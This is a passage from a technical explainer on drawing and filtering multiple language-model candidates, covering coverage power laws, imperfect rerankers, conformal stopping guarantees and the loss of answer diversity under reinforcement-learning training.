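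Quality drops if the model has to list too many answers in one response, especially with smaller models. Long texts are particularly hard to produce this way, because only a few fit into one response and separate lists tend to resemble one another.

The effect on factual accuracy depends on how many right answers there are. Zhang and colleagues tested 40 questions such as "Name a US state", each with at least 20 correct answers. Verbalized sampling found more of the correct answers, and almost everything it returned was still correct. But some questions have only one right answer. If the prompt asks for five different planets that might have the hottest surface, the set may be more likely to include the right one, but at least four of the five answers must be wrong.

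Such a list is also useless for majority voting. Each planet appears once, however likely the model is to name it, so the count doesn't reflect the model's probabilities. A system that selects by consensus should take its votes from separate draws, even if some of its candidates come from lists.

### Mixing models

Candidates can also come from more than one generator. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *No Single Best Model for Diversity*, had 18 open models write 50 answers each to 1,000 prompts from real users. They scored each set by *diversity coverage*:

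diversity coverage = total quality of the distinct answers ÷ highest total possible for 50 answers

If quality is 1 for an acceptable answer and 0 otherwise, a set with eight distinct acceptable answers scores 8/50, or 16%. Liu and colleagues used a reward model's scores instead, so their results do not measure factual accuracy.

| Source of the 50 answers | Real user prompts | Hand-picked prompts |
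|---|---|---|
| Random model for each prompt | 18.1% | 37.5% |
| Best single model overall | 23.8% | 47.0% |
| Two best models, 25 answers each | 25.6% | 45.6% |
| Best model for each prompt, chosen with hindsight | 33.0% | 59.6% |

Mixing the two best models helped a little on one set of prompts and hurt on the other. The gain disappeared on held-out prompts, where the best pair scored 23.8%, no better than the best single model. Choosing the best model for each prompt would help far more. Liu and colleagues trained a small program to predict that model from the prompt. It scored 26.3%, achieving about a quarter of the possible gain.

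The best single model on the real user prompts was a version of OLMo 2 with only about a billion parameters. On the held-out prompts, the best single model wrote 42.6 distinct answers out of 50, compared with 27.8 for a randomly chosen model, but its answers had lower average quality (3.0 against 3.7). With a strict filter, a model that writes fewer but better answers could easily be the better choice.

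Different models may also give similar answers. Jiang and colleagues found average similarities of 0.71 to 0.82 between models. Answers to the same prompt that express different ideas already have a similarity of about 0.7, so the lower end of that range does not indicate repetition, but the upper end probably does. In one case, two Qwen models wrote the same motto word for word. Jiang and colleagues warn that combining models may add little if the models share training data and methods.

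For filtering, a second model is most useful on prompts where the first almost always fails. Suppose the first model has learned a misconception, so none of its answers to a prompt is acceptable, while 20% of the second model's are. Drawing ten candidates from the first model gives a coverage of zero, while drawing five from each gives 1 − 0.8^5, or 67%. If the first model is right half the time and the second is still right 20% of the time, the same split lowers coverage only from 99.9% to 99.0%. A builder can estimate the benefit by collecting prompts on which every candidate from the first model failed and checking how often the second model gets them right.

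## How many candidates to draw

With perfect selection, the number of candidates to draw depends entirely on coverage. If each of N candidates is unacceptable with probability ε, independently of the others, the failure rate is ε^N. To get this down to a target *t*, N must be at least ln *t* ÷ ln ε. If 18% of candidates are unacceptable and the target is a 1% failure rate, that gives 4.61 ÷ 1.71 = 2.7, so three candidates should be enough, although in practice it can take hundreds.

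### Why candidates for the same prompt fail together

The formula uses one ε for every prompt, but prompts differ in difficulty. Suppose a generator fails 2% of the time on four fifths of its prompts and 82% of the time on the rest. Its average failure rate is 18%, so with ten candidates the formula gives about one failure in 28 million prompts. The actual rate is 0.2 × 0.82^10, or 2.7%, and nearly all of those failures are on the hard prompts.

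Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, prove that when difficulty varies, ε^N underestimates the failure rate for any N above 1, and that spreading the difficulties further apart at the same average can only widen the gap.

The spread in difficulty can be measured with a correlation that is 0 if all prompts are equally hard and 1 if every prompt either always succeeds or always fails. For two Llama 3 models on two sets of maths problems, with 10,000 attempts per problem, it was between 0.41 and 0.61. Apart from sharing the same difficulty, attempts at the same problem were almost independent, with a correlation of only 0.0007 across five separate runs of a small model. So ε^N works well for a single prompt if ε is that prompt's own failure rate, but not if ε is the average across prompts.

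### The Beta model and its power law

Farinhas and colleagues replace the single ε with a failure probability τ that varies according to a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. Its density is proportional to τ^(α−1) × (1−τ)^(β−1), and its average is α ÷ (α + β). The failure rate with N candidates is the average of τ^N, which works out as a product:

failure rate = α/(α+β) × (α+1)/(α+β+1) × … × (α+N−1)/(α+β+N−1)

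Each factor is the probability that the next candidate fails, given that all the earlier ones did. The factors rise towards 1 because a prompt whose first several candidates all failed is probably a hard one.

To test the model, Farinhas and colleagues translated English sentences about COVID-19 into Portuguese, Spanish and Russian. They used TowerInstruct 13B, an open translation model, to produce 50 candidates per sentence. A candidate counted as unacceptable if it scored below 0.85 on COMET-22, an automatic quality measure, so the results depend on that cut-off rather than on human judgement. The best fit was α = 0.1 and β = 0.46. With these values, the first candidate fails with probability 0.1 ÷ 0.56, or about 18%. If it does, the second fails with probability 1.1 ÷ 1.56, or about 71%. If the first nine fail, the tenth fails with probability of about 95%.

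| Candidates | Failure rate, independent (ε^N) | Failure rate, Beta model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17.9% | 17.9% |
| 2 | 3.2% | 12.6% |
| 5 | 0.02% | 8.1% |
| 10 | below 0.001% | 5.8% |
| 50 | below 0.001% | 2.8% |
| 100 | below 0.001% | 2.0% |
| 1,000 | below 0.001% | 0.7% |

For large N, the product is close to a *power law*, here 0.167 × N^(−0.46). Under ε^N, a fixed number of extra candidates halves the failure rate, whereas under a power law each halving takes 2^(1/β) times as many candidates, or about 4.5 times as many here. Ten candidates give a failure rate of 5.8%, about 45 give 2.9%, and about 200 give 1.5%. Reaching the 1% target, which seemed to take three candidates, takes about 455. That figure is an extrapolation, since the experiment stopped at 50.

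The same model fitted less well for short Python programs from DeepSeek-Coder 7B, with α = 0.1 and β = 0.309. For these programs, the first candidate fails 24% of the time, and each halving of the failure rate takes more than nine times as many candidates.

The power law comes from the hardest prompts. After N draws, the prompts that still have no acceptable candidate are mostly those where each draw has less than about a 1 in N chance of success. In the translation fit, 2.3% of sentences have a success rate below 1 in 100, close to the 2.0% failure rate with 100 candidates. For more than half of the sentences, a single draw fails less than 1% of the time, so a second candidate adds little.

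The argument doesn't require a Beta distribution. *More Bang for the Buck* (2026) gives a short derivation for any distribution in which the density of prompts with a small success rate *p* is roughly *c* × *p*^(β−1). For large N, the chance that all N draws fail, (1 − *p*)^N, is close to e^(−*p*N). Averaging this over the prompts gives

failure rate ≈ ∫ *c* × *p*^(β−1) × e^(−*p*N) d*p* = *c* × Γ(β) × N^(−β)

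where Γ(β), the gamma function, is a constant that doesn't depend on N. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) proves the converse as well: a power law appears only if the success rates are distributed in this way near zero. If even the hardest prompts succeed one time in five, the failure rate falls exponentially after all.

### Rerankers that make mistakes

Farinhas and colleagues also ask whether the failure rate still approaches zero when the reranker is imperfect. In their first model, the *Mallows model*, the reranker's top choice is the truly best candidate with some probability, the second best with *q* times that probability, the third best with *q*² times, and so on. A *q* of 0 describes a perfect reranker and a *q* of 1 a random one. For independent candidates and *q* between 0 and 1,

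failure rate = ([*q*(1−ε) + ε]^N − *q*^N) ÷ (1 − *q*^N)

For large N, the failure rate falls as fast as it would with a perfect reranker and a worse generator, one that fails with probability *q*(1−ε) + ε instead of *q*. With ε = 0.18 and *q* = 0.5, that probability is 0.59. With these values, the failure rate is 4.2% for five candidates and 0.4% for ten, and it approaches zero as N grows.

This result assumes a Mallows reranker with *q* = 0.5, which picks the best candidate about half the time, even from a thousand. A real reranker probably does worse with a set that large.

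A reranker that is better than random may still not bring the failure rate to zero, however many candidates it has. Farinhas and colleagues describe one that picks the best of N candidates with a probability proportional to N, the second best with N − 1, and so on down to 1 for the worst. It always favours better candidates, but its failure rate levels off at ε² as N grows. With ε = 0.18, it fails 5.9% of the time with ten candidates, 3.5% with 100 and never less than 3.2%. Even with unlimited candidates, it only matches a perfect reranker with two. A filter with a fixed false acceptance rate has a similar limit, the precision ceiling.

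A third model allows the reranker to choose very bad candidates more often than the Mallows model. The reranker's failure rate still approaches zero, but more slowly. Farinhas and colleagues found that this model suited several of their tasks better. They also prove that if a reranker's failure rate approaches zero at every fixed level of difficulty, it also does so when difficulty varies, provided no group of prompts is impossible.

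### Prompts that never succeed

The Beta model gives every prompt some chance of success, so its failure rate has no lower limit. If the generator never produces an acceptable output for some share π₀ of prompts, whatever the reason, the failure rate becomes

failure rate = π₀ + (1 − π₀) × (failure rate on the other prompts)

Suppose 3% of prompts are impossible and the rest follow the translation curve. The system would then fail on 8.7% of prompts with ten candidates, 4.9% with 100 and 3.7% with 1,000. The failure rate can never fall below 3%, and going from 100 to 1,000 candidates lowers it by only about 1.2 percentage points. *Beyond Pass@k* (2025) points out that coverage at very large N measures only how many prompts have a success rate above zero, not how reliably the model handles them.

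The benefit of drawing more candidates varies between tasks. In the maths experiments that Bay and Yearick analysed, both models solved 98% of the harder set of problems with 10,000 attempts, even though the smaller model was right only 27% of the time on a single attempt. Correct answers can be harder to generate when a model must recall facts. *Inside-Out* (2025) describes questions where a model didn't give the correct answer once in 1,000 attempts, although its internal knowledge was good enough to rank that answer above every incorrect one.

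A small test cannot show whether a prompt is impossible or just very hard. If 100 candidates all fail, the true success rate could be zero, or it could be as high as 3%, in which case another 100 candidates would probably include an acceptable one.

### Several requirements at once

An output usually has to meet several requirements at once. If half the candidates are factual, 90% are non-toxic, and the two properties are independent, then 0.5 × 0.9 = 45% pass both checks. If they are not independent, the share can be as low as 40%, when every toxic candidate is factual, or as high as 50%, when every toxic candidate is false.

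Drawing ten candidates makes up for this difference almost completely, as long as all prompts are alike. The last row below shows a different kind of correlation, where the averages are the same but all the toxic outputs come from one tenth of the prompts, for which every candidate is toxic.

| Relationship between the faults | One candidate passes both checks | At least one of ten passes both |
|---|---|---|
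| Independent, all prompts alike | 45% | 99.7% |
| Toxic candidates are always false | 50% | 99.9% |
| Toxic candidates are always factual | 40% | 99.4% |
| One prompt in ten gives only toxic candidates | 45% | 89.9% |

With a single candidate, the first and last cases look identical. To tell them apart, a builder has to draw several candidates for each prompt and check whether the failures cluster.

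Multiplying pass rates becomes less reliable as requirements are added. *SWE-IF* (2025), a benchmark for following instructions in programming tasks, describes the chance of meeting all instructions as falling multiplicatively. With three or more instructions, most advanced models scored below 50%. But *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (2026) tested 15 models with up to a dozen or so instructions per prompt. With eight instructions, the models followed each one 40.7% of the time on average. If successes were independent, the models would have followed all eight in 0.407^8, or 0.08%, of cases. They actually did so in 5.7%, about 75 times as often, probably partly because strong models and easy prompts account for most of the complete successes.

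Measuring coverage separately for each requirement can also be very misleading. If there are five independent requirements and each candidate has a 50% chance of meeting each one, a set of five candidates has a 97% chance of including one that meets any given requirement, but only a 15% chance of including one that meets all five. The relevant label is therefore whether a candidate meets every requirement.

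### Estimating the number from a pilot

A builder can estimate the curve for a particular application with a labelled pilot:

1. Collect a few hundred prompts from real use and draw perhaps 20 candidates for each, with the same model, settings and prompting method that the finished system will use.
2. Label each candidate as acceptable or not, with people or a check that is more reliable than the filter.
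3. Calculate coverage for every number of candidates up to 20.
4. Fit a curve to predict coverage beyond 20.
5. Choose the smallest N that meets the target, and test it on new prompts.

For the third step, there is an exact formula. If *s* of a prompt's *b* candidates are acceptable, the estimated coverage of *k* draws is

1 − C(*b*−*s*, *k*) ÷ C(*b*, *k*)

where C(*b*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* items from *b*. This is the share of all possible groups of *k* that contain an acceptable candidate. With 2 acceptable candidates out of 20, the coverage of five draws is 1 − 8,568 ÷ 15,504, or 45%. Averaging over all prompts gives one point on the curve.

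The fourth step is harder. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues, 2025) explains why the usual method, fitting a straight line to the points on logarithmic axes, predicts badly. The points all come from the same samples, so they aren't independent, and some are much noisier than others. The power law also holds only for large N, while the pilot covers small N. In the paper's tests, the fitted lines sometimes predicted success rates above 100%.

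They recommend fitting the Beta distribution directly to each prompt's number of successes and attempts, choosing the α and β that make those counts most probable. (Their α and β describe success rates, so their α corresponds to the β of Farinhas and colleagues, and vice versa.) They tested this on maths problems, programming problems and harmful requests, for each of which earlier researchers had drawn 10,000 samples. Using at most 10,000 samples in total across all prompts, their method predicted coverage at up to 1,000 attempts more accurately than the alternatives.

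Kazdan and colleagues also change which prompts get the most pilot samples. Each new sample goes to the prompt with the fewest successes so far, with ties going to the prompt with the fewest attempts. At N = 100, it matters a great deal whether a hard prompt succeeds 1% or 0.1% of the time, but not whether an easy one succeeds 25% or 75% of the time. In simulations, this allocation helped most when a few very hard prompts were mixed with many easy ones. On the real data, they could not clearly separate its benefit from that of the better fit.

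The method assumes that no prompt has a success rate of exactly zero, so its predictions can be too optimistic. A cautious builder could draw a few hundred more candidates for each prompt that never succeeded in the pilot, then assume that the prompts that still fail will do so however many candidates are drawn.

The fitted curve also shows when to stop adding candidates. With β = 0.46, doubling the number of candidates removes about 27% of the remaining failures, whether from 5 to 10 or from 500 to 1,000. A real filter loses some of that gain.

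### Choosing a number with a guarantee

The estimate from a pilot could be too low by chance. Wang, Fan and Wang (2025), in *SAFER*, allow for this when choosing N. For each possible N, they count the labelled prompts with no acceptable answer among the first N candidates. They then use an exact confidence bound for proportions to calculate the highest true failure rate reasonably compatible with that count. The system uses the smallest N for which this upper bound meets the target.

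With 300 labelled prompts, a target failure rate of 5% and 95% confidence, at most 8 prompts (2.7%) may fail. A builder who accepts a 5% failure rate in the pilot will therefore often choose too few candidates. If no number of candidates up to a fixed maximum meets this limit, SAFER gives no guarantee for that target.

Wang and colleagues compared SAFER with TRON, an earlier method that ignored prompts where the model never found an acceptable answer. When the target failure rate was 3%, TRON's rate with one model was above 6%. SAFER met its targets with all five models tested. However, an answer counted as correct if its similarity to the reference answer was at least 0.6, which some wrong answers might reach.

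SAFER then filters the candidates with a second threshold, set so that the filter rarely removes every correct answer. If sampling fails to produce a correct answer for at most 5% of questions, and filtering removes every correct answer for at most 10% of the rest, the combined failure rate is at most 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.10, or 14.5%. On trivia questions, the measured failure rates were between 12.5% and 13.8%.

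### Stopping rules

A fixed N wastes candidates on easy prompts. Quach, Fisch and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Language Modeling*, let the number vary by drawing candidates one at a time:

1. The system draws a candidate and discards it if its quality score is too low or if it is too similar to one already kept.
2. Otherwise, it adds the candidate to the set and calculates a confidence score for the whole set, such as the highest quality score in it.
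3. It stops when that confidence is high enough or when it reaches a maximum number of draws, which was 20 in their experiments.

The three thresholds come from *conformal* calibration, a family of methods that use labelled examples to turn any score, however poor, into a guarantee. For each combination of thresholds, the builder runs the procedure on the labelled prompts and counts the sets that contain nothing acceptable. A statistical test then gives the probability of so few failures if the true failure rate were above the target. With 300 prompts and a target of 5%, eight failures give a probability of at most 3.4%. Trying many combinations makes it more likely that one passes by luck, so the test becomes stricter. With a simple correction for ten combinations, at most five prompts may fail. If no combination passes, the method returns no valid setting, which happens more often when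 the maximum number of draws is small.

For a target failure rate of 5% and 95% confidence, the guarantee is that at least 95 out of 100 calibrations will produce thresholds for which at least 95% of new prompts get a set containing an acceptable output. Quach and colleagues tested it on radiology reports, news summaries and trivia questions, and the average failure rate never exceeded the target. On the trivia questions, using the model's probabilities to decide when to stop drawing made the sets less than half as large on average as drawing a fixed number.

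The guarantee applies to the whole set, so a system that returns only one member can still return a bad one. The guarantee also depends on the labels. For news summaries, Quach and colleagues counted a candidate as acceptable if it overlapped enough with a human-written summary, so a summary with a wrong date could pass. Finally, the guarantee assumes that new prompts resemble the labelled ones, so it no longer holds if users start asking about a different subject.

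The guarantee is also an average over prompts. If one prompt in ten is hard, a system can reach 95% by succeeding on 99% of the easy prompts and only 59% of the hard ones. *Conditional Factuality Controlled LLMs with Generalization Certificates via Conformal Sampling* (Ye, Pan and Li, 2026) addresses this by letting the acceptance threshold depend on features of the prompt, such as its estimated difficulty. Hard prompts get a looser threshold, so more of their candidates stay in the set. The guarantee then holds for groups of prompts defined by the chosen features. No method can give an exact guarantee for every individual prompt without further assumptions, and a looser threshold can't help if none of the candidates is acceptable.

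*Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* (Emmenegger, Olausson and colleagues, 2026) gives a guarantee for the single output the user sees. Another language model scores each claim in a candidate, and the candidate's total is the product of those scores, so three claims with scores of 0.95, 0.9 and 0.8 give 0.68. The system keeps the candidates above a calibrated threshold and returns one of them at random, but it treats "no answer" as an extra candidate with a small fixed weight. If that weight is 5% and 4 out of 20 candidates pass, the system abstains with probability 0.05 ÷ (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.2), or 21%. If none passes, it always abstains.

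Calibration keeps the error of the returned outputs, averaged over both calibration sets and prompts, below the target. An abstention counts as error-free, so a system with a weak generator can meet any target by rarely answering. The error rate is therefore hard to interpret without the abstention rate. On biographies and maths problems, the method met its targets and gave more useful answers than deleting doubtful claims from finished text did.

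Builders can easily invalidate these guarantees while collecting the labelled data. *Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration* (2026) proves for a related method that the number of draws may depend on the prompt and on the candidates so far, but not on the correct answer. Stopping at the first correct candidate saves labelling work but breaks that condition, because the number of draws then depends on the correct answer, which the finished system won't have.

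Other stopping rules aim to save compute and offer no guarantee about failures. *BEACON* (Wan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) updates an estimate of the prompt's reward distribution after each draw, and stops when the expected improvement from another candidate is too small to justify the extra compute. This reduced the number of samples by up to 80% at similar quality. But the rule may stop early on a prompt where every candidate is bad, because the expected improvement is small there too.

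## When the generator offers nothing acceptable

Drawing more candidates doesn't help on a prompt where the generator never produces an acceptable answer. Sometimes it fails because the model lacks a fact it needs. Training can also cause this failure, by making a model more reliable in general while removing the rare good answers it used to give on hard prompts.

Suppose each output from generator A has a 30% chance of being acceptable, whatever the prompt. Generator B's outputs are always acceptable on 80% of prompts and never acceptable on the rest.

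| Candidates | Coverage, A | Coverage, B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 80% |
| 2 | 51% | 80% |
| 5 | 83% | 80% |
| 10 | 97% | 80% |

A is the better choice for a system that draws ten candidates and has a good filter, even though B would do much better in a test of single outputs. The filter must be good because 70% of A's candidates are unacceptable. When at least one of the ten candidates is acceptable, the system must pick an acceptable one more than 82% of the time to beat B.

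### Mode-seeking and the two directions of KL divergence

Several common kinds of training make a model more like B. The usual explanation relies on *KL divergence*, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another:

KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(y) × ln(p(y) ÷ q(y))

The sum runs over all outputs y. The result is zero if the two distributions are identical, and swapping p and q usually changes it. If training pulls a model towards a target distribution, the *forward* KL is KL(target ‖ model) and the *reverse* KL is KL(model ‖ target).

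Suppose a prompt asks for a capital city and its country. The target gives "Paris, France" and "Rome, Italy" 49% each and the two mismatched pairs 1% each. Suppose also that the model is too simple to link the two words, so it picks the city and the country independently. It could pick each word half the time, or it could pick "Paris" and "France" 98% of the time each:

| | Target | Spread-out model | Concentrated model |
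|---|---|---|---|
| Paris, France | 49% | 25% | 96.04% |
| Rome, Italy | 49% | 25% | 0.04% |
| Paris, Italy | 1% | 25% | 1.96% |
| Rome, France | 1% | 25% | 1.96% |
| Forward KL | | 0.60 | 3.14 |
| Reverse KL | | 1.27 | 0.67 |

Forward KL averages over the target's outputs, so it is large when the model almost never produces something common in the target. It favours the spread-out model, which covers both correct answers but is wrong half the time. Reverse KL averages over the model's own outputs, so it is large when the model often produces something rare in the target. It favours the concentrated model, which is right 96% of the time but almost never produces "Rome, Italy". Researchers call reverse KL *mode-seeking* because it concentrates probability on one or a few kinds of good output and leaves little for the others.

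*Optimistic Reinforcement Learning by Forward Kullback-Leibler Divergence Optimization* (2021) explains that the direction of the KL divergence matters when the model can't express the whole target. If the model could match the target exactly, both divergences would be zero. Mode-seeking can also have a benefit. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) argues that training with reverse KL disturbs a model's older knowledge less than ordinary fine-tuning, which minimises forward KL. A model can therefore keep its general knowledge and still lose alternative answers to a particular prompt.

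### The ideal result of pass/fail training

A developer can use a filter's verdict as the reward in reinforcement learning. Let v(y) be 1 if output y passes and 0 if it fails. The usual training objective is to maximise

average of v(y) − β × KL(model ‖ original model)

where β sets the penalty for moving away from the original model. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, works out what a perfectly flexible model would learn from this. He defines a target distribution

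target(y) = original(y) × e^(v(y)/β) ÷ Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Putting this definition into the formula for reverse KL gives

KL(model ‖ target) = KL(model ‖ original) − (average of v(y)) ÷ β + ln Z

Multiplying both sides by −β turns the right-hand side into the training objective minus a constant. Maximising the objective is therefore the same as minimising the reverse KL to this target.

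The target multiplies the probability of every passing output by the same number, e^(1/β), before rescaling. In the planet example, the acceptable answers B and C have probabilities of 0.26 and 0.20, and the others total 0.54. The share of acceptable outputs in the target is then

0.46 × e^(1/β) ÷ (0.46 × e^(1/β) + 0.54)

The combined probability of the acceptable answers, B and C, is 70% for β = 1, 86% for β = 0.5 and 98% for β = 0.25. B stays 1.3 times as probable as C at each value. As β approaches zero, the unacceptable answers disappear, leaving B with 57% and C with 43%. Sampling from the original model until a perfect filter accepts an answer gives the same probabilities. Ideal training would build the filter into the model, avoid the extra draws and keep every acceptable answer.

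The value of β is hard to interpret by itself. Dymetman calculates that a target pass rate of 90% requires a β of 0.23 if 10% of the original model's outputs pass, but 0.45 if half do. He suggests choosing the pass rate first and calculating β from it.

### Why real training keeps fewer answers

Real models generally can't represent this ideal distribution exactly. Memorising one passing text is easier for a model than giving every passing text its correct share, which requires coordinating choices across the whole output. When β is small, even a slight gain in pass rate outweighs a large loss of variety, so training moves towards the few texts that pass most reliably. When β is zero, as in some recent training methods, nothing in the training objective favours variety, so a model that always returns answer B scores as well as one that returns both B and C.

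Dymetman illustrates this with a model small enough to calculate exactly. It generates three digits, each 0, 1 or 2, and an output passes if the first and last digits match. The model's choice of last digit can depend only on the middle one, so it can't match the last digit to the first directly. With β = 0.2, training put 97% of the probability on 000, 111 and 222. With β = 0.1, it put 97% on 000 alone. The other six passing sequences, such as 010, make up about 49% of the ideal distribution but almost vanished in both cases.

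Forward KL preserved more variety, but the best model it could produce passed only about 39% of the time, compared with 35% for the original. Dymetman also tried a more flexible model that could represent the ideal distribution. It still collapsed when β was small, because training pushed strongly towards a higher pass rate early on. He presents the argument as a qualitative prediction, since it rests partly on observations about what is easy for language models.

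Random sampling makes the problem worse. The popular training algorithm *GRPO* draws a small group of outputs for each prompt and raises the probability of those that score above the group's average. Li, Galhotra and Cardie (2026), in *Preserving Reasoning Diversity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards via Adaptive Replay*, simulated this process with two kinds of correct answer. Even when both started equally probable, chance differences between groups accumulated until one kind dominated, and smaller groups generally made the imbalance worse. In 92.4% of 900 runs with various settings, one kind became so rare that it was expected to appear less than once per group. Only 2.6% of those runs recovered within the next 200 training steps.

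Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, show that a small initial difference grows even without sampling noise. In a simplified model of training, the ratio between the probabilities of two answers changes according to

growth rate of ln(p₁ ÷ p₂) = p₁ × a₁ − p₂ × a₂

where *a* is an answer's reward minus the average reward. Suppose two correct answers have probabilities of 0.3 and 0.2 and everything else is wrong. The average reward is 0.5, so both answers have an *a* of 0.5, and the growth rate is 0.15 − 0.10 = 0.05. The more common answer pulls ahead although both are equally good. The effect weakens as wrong answers disappear, because *a* shrinks towards zero, so the amount of collapse depends partly on how long training lasts.

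### How much variety models lose

Kirk and colleagues reported in 2023 that reinforcement learning from human feedback made a model's outputs less varied, both for the same input and across different inputs. *Direct Diversity Optimization for Diverse Successful Trajectories in Preference Post-Training* (2026) cites their result and later work that found the same for direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse outputs.

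More recently, researchers have traced the loss to particular stages of training. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, drew 16 outputs per prompt from 13 versions of Olmo 3, an open seven-billion-parameter model, on 15 tasks that included news summaries. They measured variety by how different the outputs' embeddings were. The table shows how much of the original model's variety each stage removed or restored. "Think" reasons before answering, "Instruct" answers directly, and "RL-Zero" skips the first two stages.

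| Version | Fine-tuning on examples | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62% | −4% | +4% | 38% |
| Instruct | −38% | −23% | −5% | 34% |
| RL-Zero | | | −7% | 93% |

Fine-tuning on examples removed the most variety. The Think model's examples came from only two other language models, which probably explains why it lost more variety at first. Variety of wording stayed about the same or increased, so a builder who counted distinct words would have missed the loss. Turning off the Think model's reasoning lowered its accuracy on hard tasks and didn't restore the lost variety.

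Some of the lost variety consisted of wrong answers, so Karouzos and colleagues repeated the measurement on correct outputs alone, using tasks with automatic checks. On an instruction-following test, 83% of the loss remained, while on a set of programming problems only 38% did. Losing variety also doesn't always reduce coverage, the share of problems solved at least once in several attempts. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the trained models produced only about 1.3 distinct outputs in 16 attempts. Yet with 16 attempts every model, including the original, solved 94% to 97% of the problems. With one attempt, the original solved 56% and the Think model 93%.

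For the same reason, Yu, Li and Wu (2026), in *Not All Entropy Is Equal*, advise against judging a model by entropy, the overall randomness of its tokens. Low entropy could mean that training removed errors, alternative phrasings or whole ways of solving a problem. One training method brought entropy close to zero early on, but the resulting seven-billion-parameter model still solved 71% of problems on a standard maths test. For a filter, the useful measure is the number of distinct answers among the acceptable candidates.

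Leading models produce few distinct solutions, even to problems that have many. In *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR*, d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues (2026) built tasks with many correct solutions and a program that identifies each one. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model from July 2026, answered 128 map-colouring-style problems eight times each. All 1,024 answers were correct, but each set of eight contained only 1.16 different solutions on average. On programming problems with several hundred valid results, about 500 draws produced between one and four of them. If a filter rejects the solution a model usually gives, hundreds more draws may produce almost no alternatives.

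### Does training reduce coverage?

*Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR) rewards a model based on an automatic check, such as comparing a maths answer with the known solution. Researchers disagree about whether it shrinks the set of problems a model can solve.

The best-known evidence for this comes from Yue and colleagues (2025), as summarised in *What Outcome RL Buys* (2026). Trained models did better on the first attempt, but the original models overtook them when both had many attempts. On two maths tests, with up to 1,024 attempts, only 0% to 1% of the problems were solvable by the trained model but not the original. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports the same pattern for Qwen3-14B, an open model. Training raised its success rate by 2.1 percentage points with one attempt but lowered it from 66.7% to 63.3% with 64 attempts. That drop is weak evidence by itself, since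 it would amount to one problem on a 30-problem test.

*AuXSpec* (2026) found the opposite on a different task, writing formal specifications for computer programs. The trained model led at every number of attempts and solved 96.3% of the problems with 256 attempts, compared with 85.7% for its starting model. It solved 33 problems that the starting model did not, and missed only one that the starting model solved. Its lead shrank from 13.0 percentage points at 128 attempts to 10.6 at 256, partly because it had few problems left to solve. In Li and colleagues' experiments with small models, GRPO slightly raised the average success rate with eight attempts, from 44.2% to 45.4% in one case.

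These results may be compatible. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) predicts that the losses fall on *boundary* prompts, where the original model succeeds only rarely. Training may reinforce a wrong approach to such a prompt before a correct answer ever turns up in the samples. Suppose the original model succeeds 2% of the time on each of a group of hard prompts, and training raises this to 50% on half of them and lowers it to zero on the others:

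| Attempts | Coverage before training | Coverage after training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 25% |
| 10 | 18% | 50% |
| 256 | 99% | 50% |

Training would appear to greatly increase coverage in a study that used ten attempts, but to greatly reduce it in one that used 256. Most filtering systems draw far fewer than 256 candidates, so a trained model will often give them better coverage.

Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2025), in *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, measured the trade-off on mathematical proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. They started from a seven-billion-parameter model that could already write Lean proofs, trained it on about 10,000 problems and tested it on 200 others. Their method directly targets the ideal distribution described above, the original model conditioned on passing. They measured distance to that target using a divergence with a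 setting α, which gives forward KL at 0 and approaches reverse KL near 1.

| Training | Solved with 1 draw | Solved with 256 draws |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 55.3% | 86.5% |
| GRPO, no KL penalty | 70.0% | 81.0% |
| GRPO, strong KL penalty | 60.7% | 87.0% |
| GRPO, bonus for unlikely proofs | 67.7% | 86.0% |
| New method, α = 0.25 | 62.0% | 88.5% |
| New method, α = 0.999 | 71.7% | 81.5% |

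Training with GRPO without a penalty raised the model's single-draw success rate by almost 15 points, but with 256 draws the trained model solved 11 fewer problems than the original. The original overtook it at about 16 draws. On one problem that the researchers examined closely, the trained model wrote the same proof 16 times.

No method was best in both columns. Setting α = 0.25 gave the best coverage, but by only four problems over the original model and three over GRPO with a strong KL penalty. The evidence for the trade-off is therefore stronger than the evidence for any one remedy. A builder should compare generators at the number of candidates the finished system will draw.

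### Training that keeps more answers

If builders can train the generator, the simplest way to preserve variety is to sample from the original model, filter the outputs and fine-tune the model on those that pass. Kruszewski and colleagues show that this minimises forward KL to the ideal distribution. The method wastes many samples if few of the original model's outputs pass, and the model can overfit if the accepted set is small.

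Forward KL doesn't guarantee variety when it serves only as a penalty alongside a reward. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) derives a limit on what the less rewarding kinds of answer can keep:

share of all other kinds of answer ≤ β × (their original share) ÷ (reward gap)

If the best kind of answer started at 20%, the others earn at least 0.1 less reward, and β is 0.01, the others can together keep at most 8% (0.01 × 0.8 ÷ 0.1). Small differences in how reliably answers pass a filter can therefore remove most of the alternatives.

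*Replay* methods store correct answers and train the model on them again, so it can still learn from answers it has stopped producing. d'Aliberti and colleagues keep one example of each distinct correct solution and replay all of them equally often. On a model with half a billion parameters, their main version nearly doubled both the success rate with eight attempts and the number of distinct solutions, compared with a standard training method. Li and colleagues store varied correct answers from the original model and replay only those that training has made less probable. Their gain was much smaller on a similar model, where the average success rate with eight attempts rose from 45.4% with GRPO to 46.9% with their method.

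In one test, d'Aliberti and colleagues generated eight answers per problem, then removed an ingredient or a colour that the answers could use. Models trained with replay were more likely to have a valid answer left among the eight. A filter creates the same situation when it enforces a rule the generator never saw in training.

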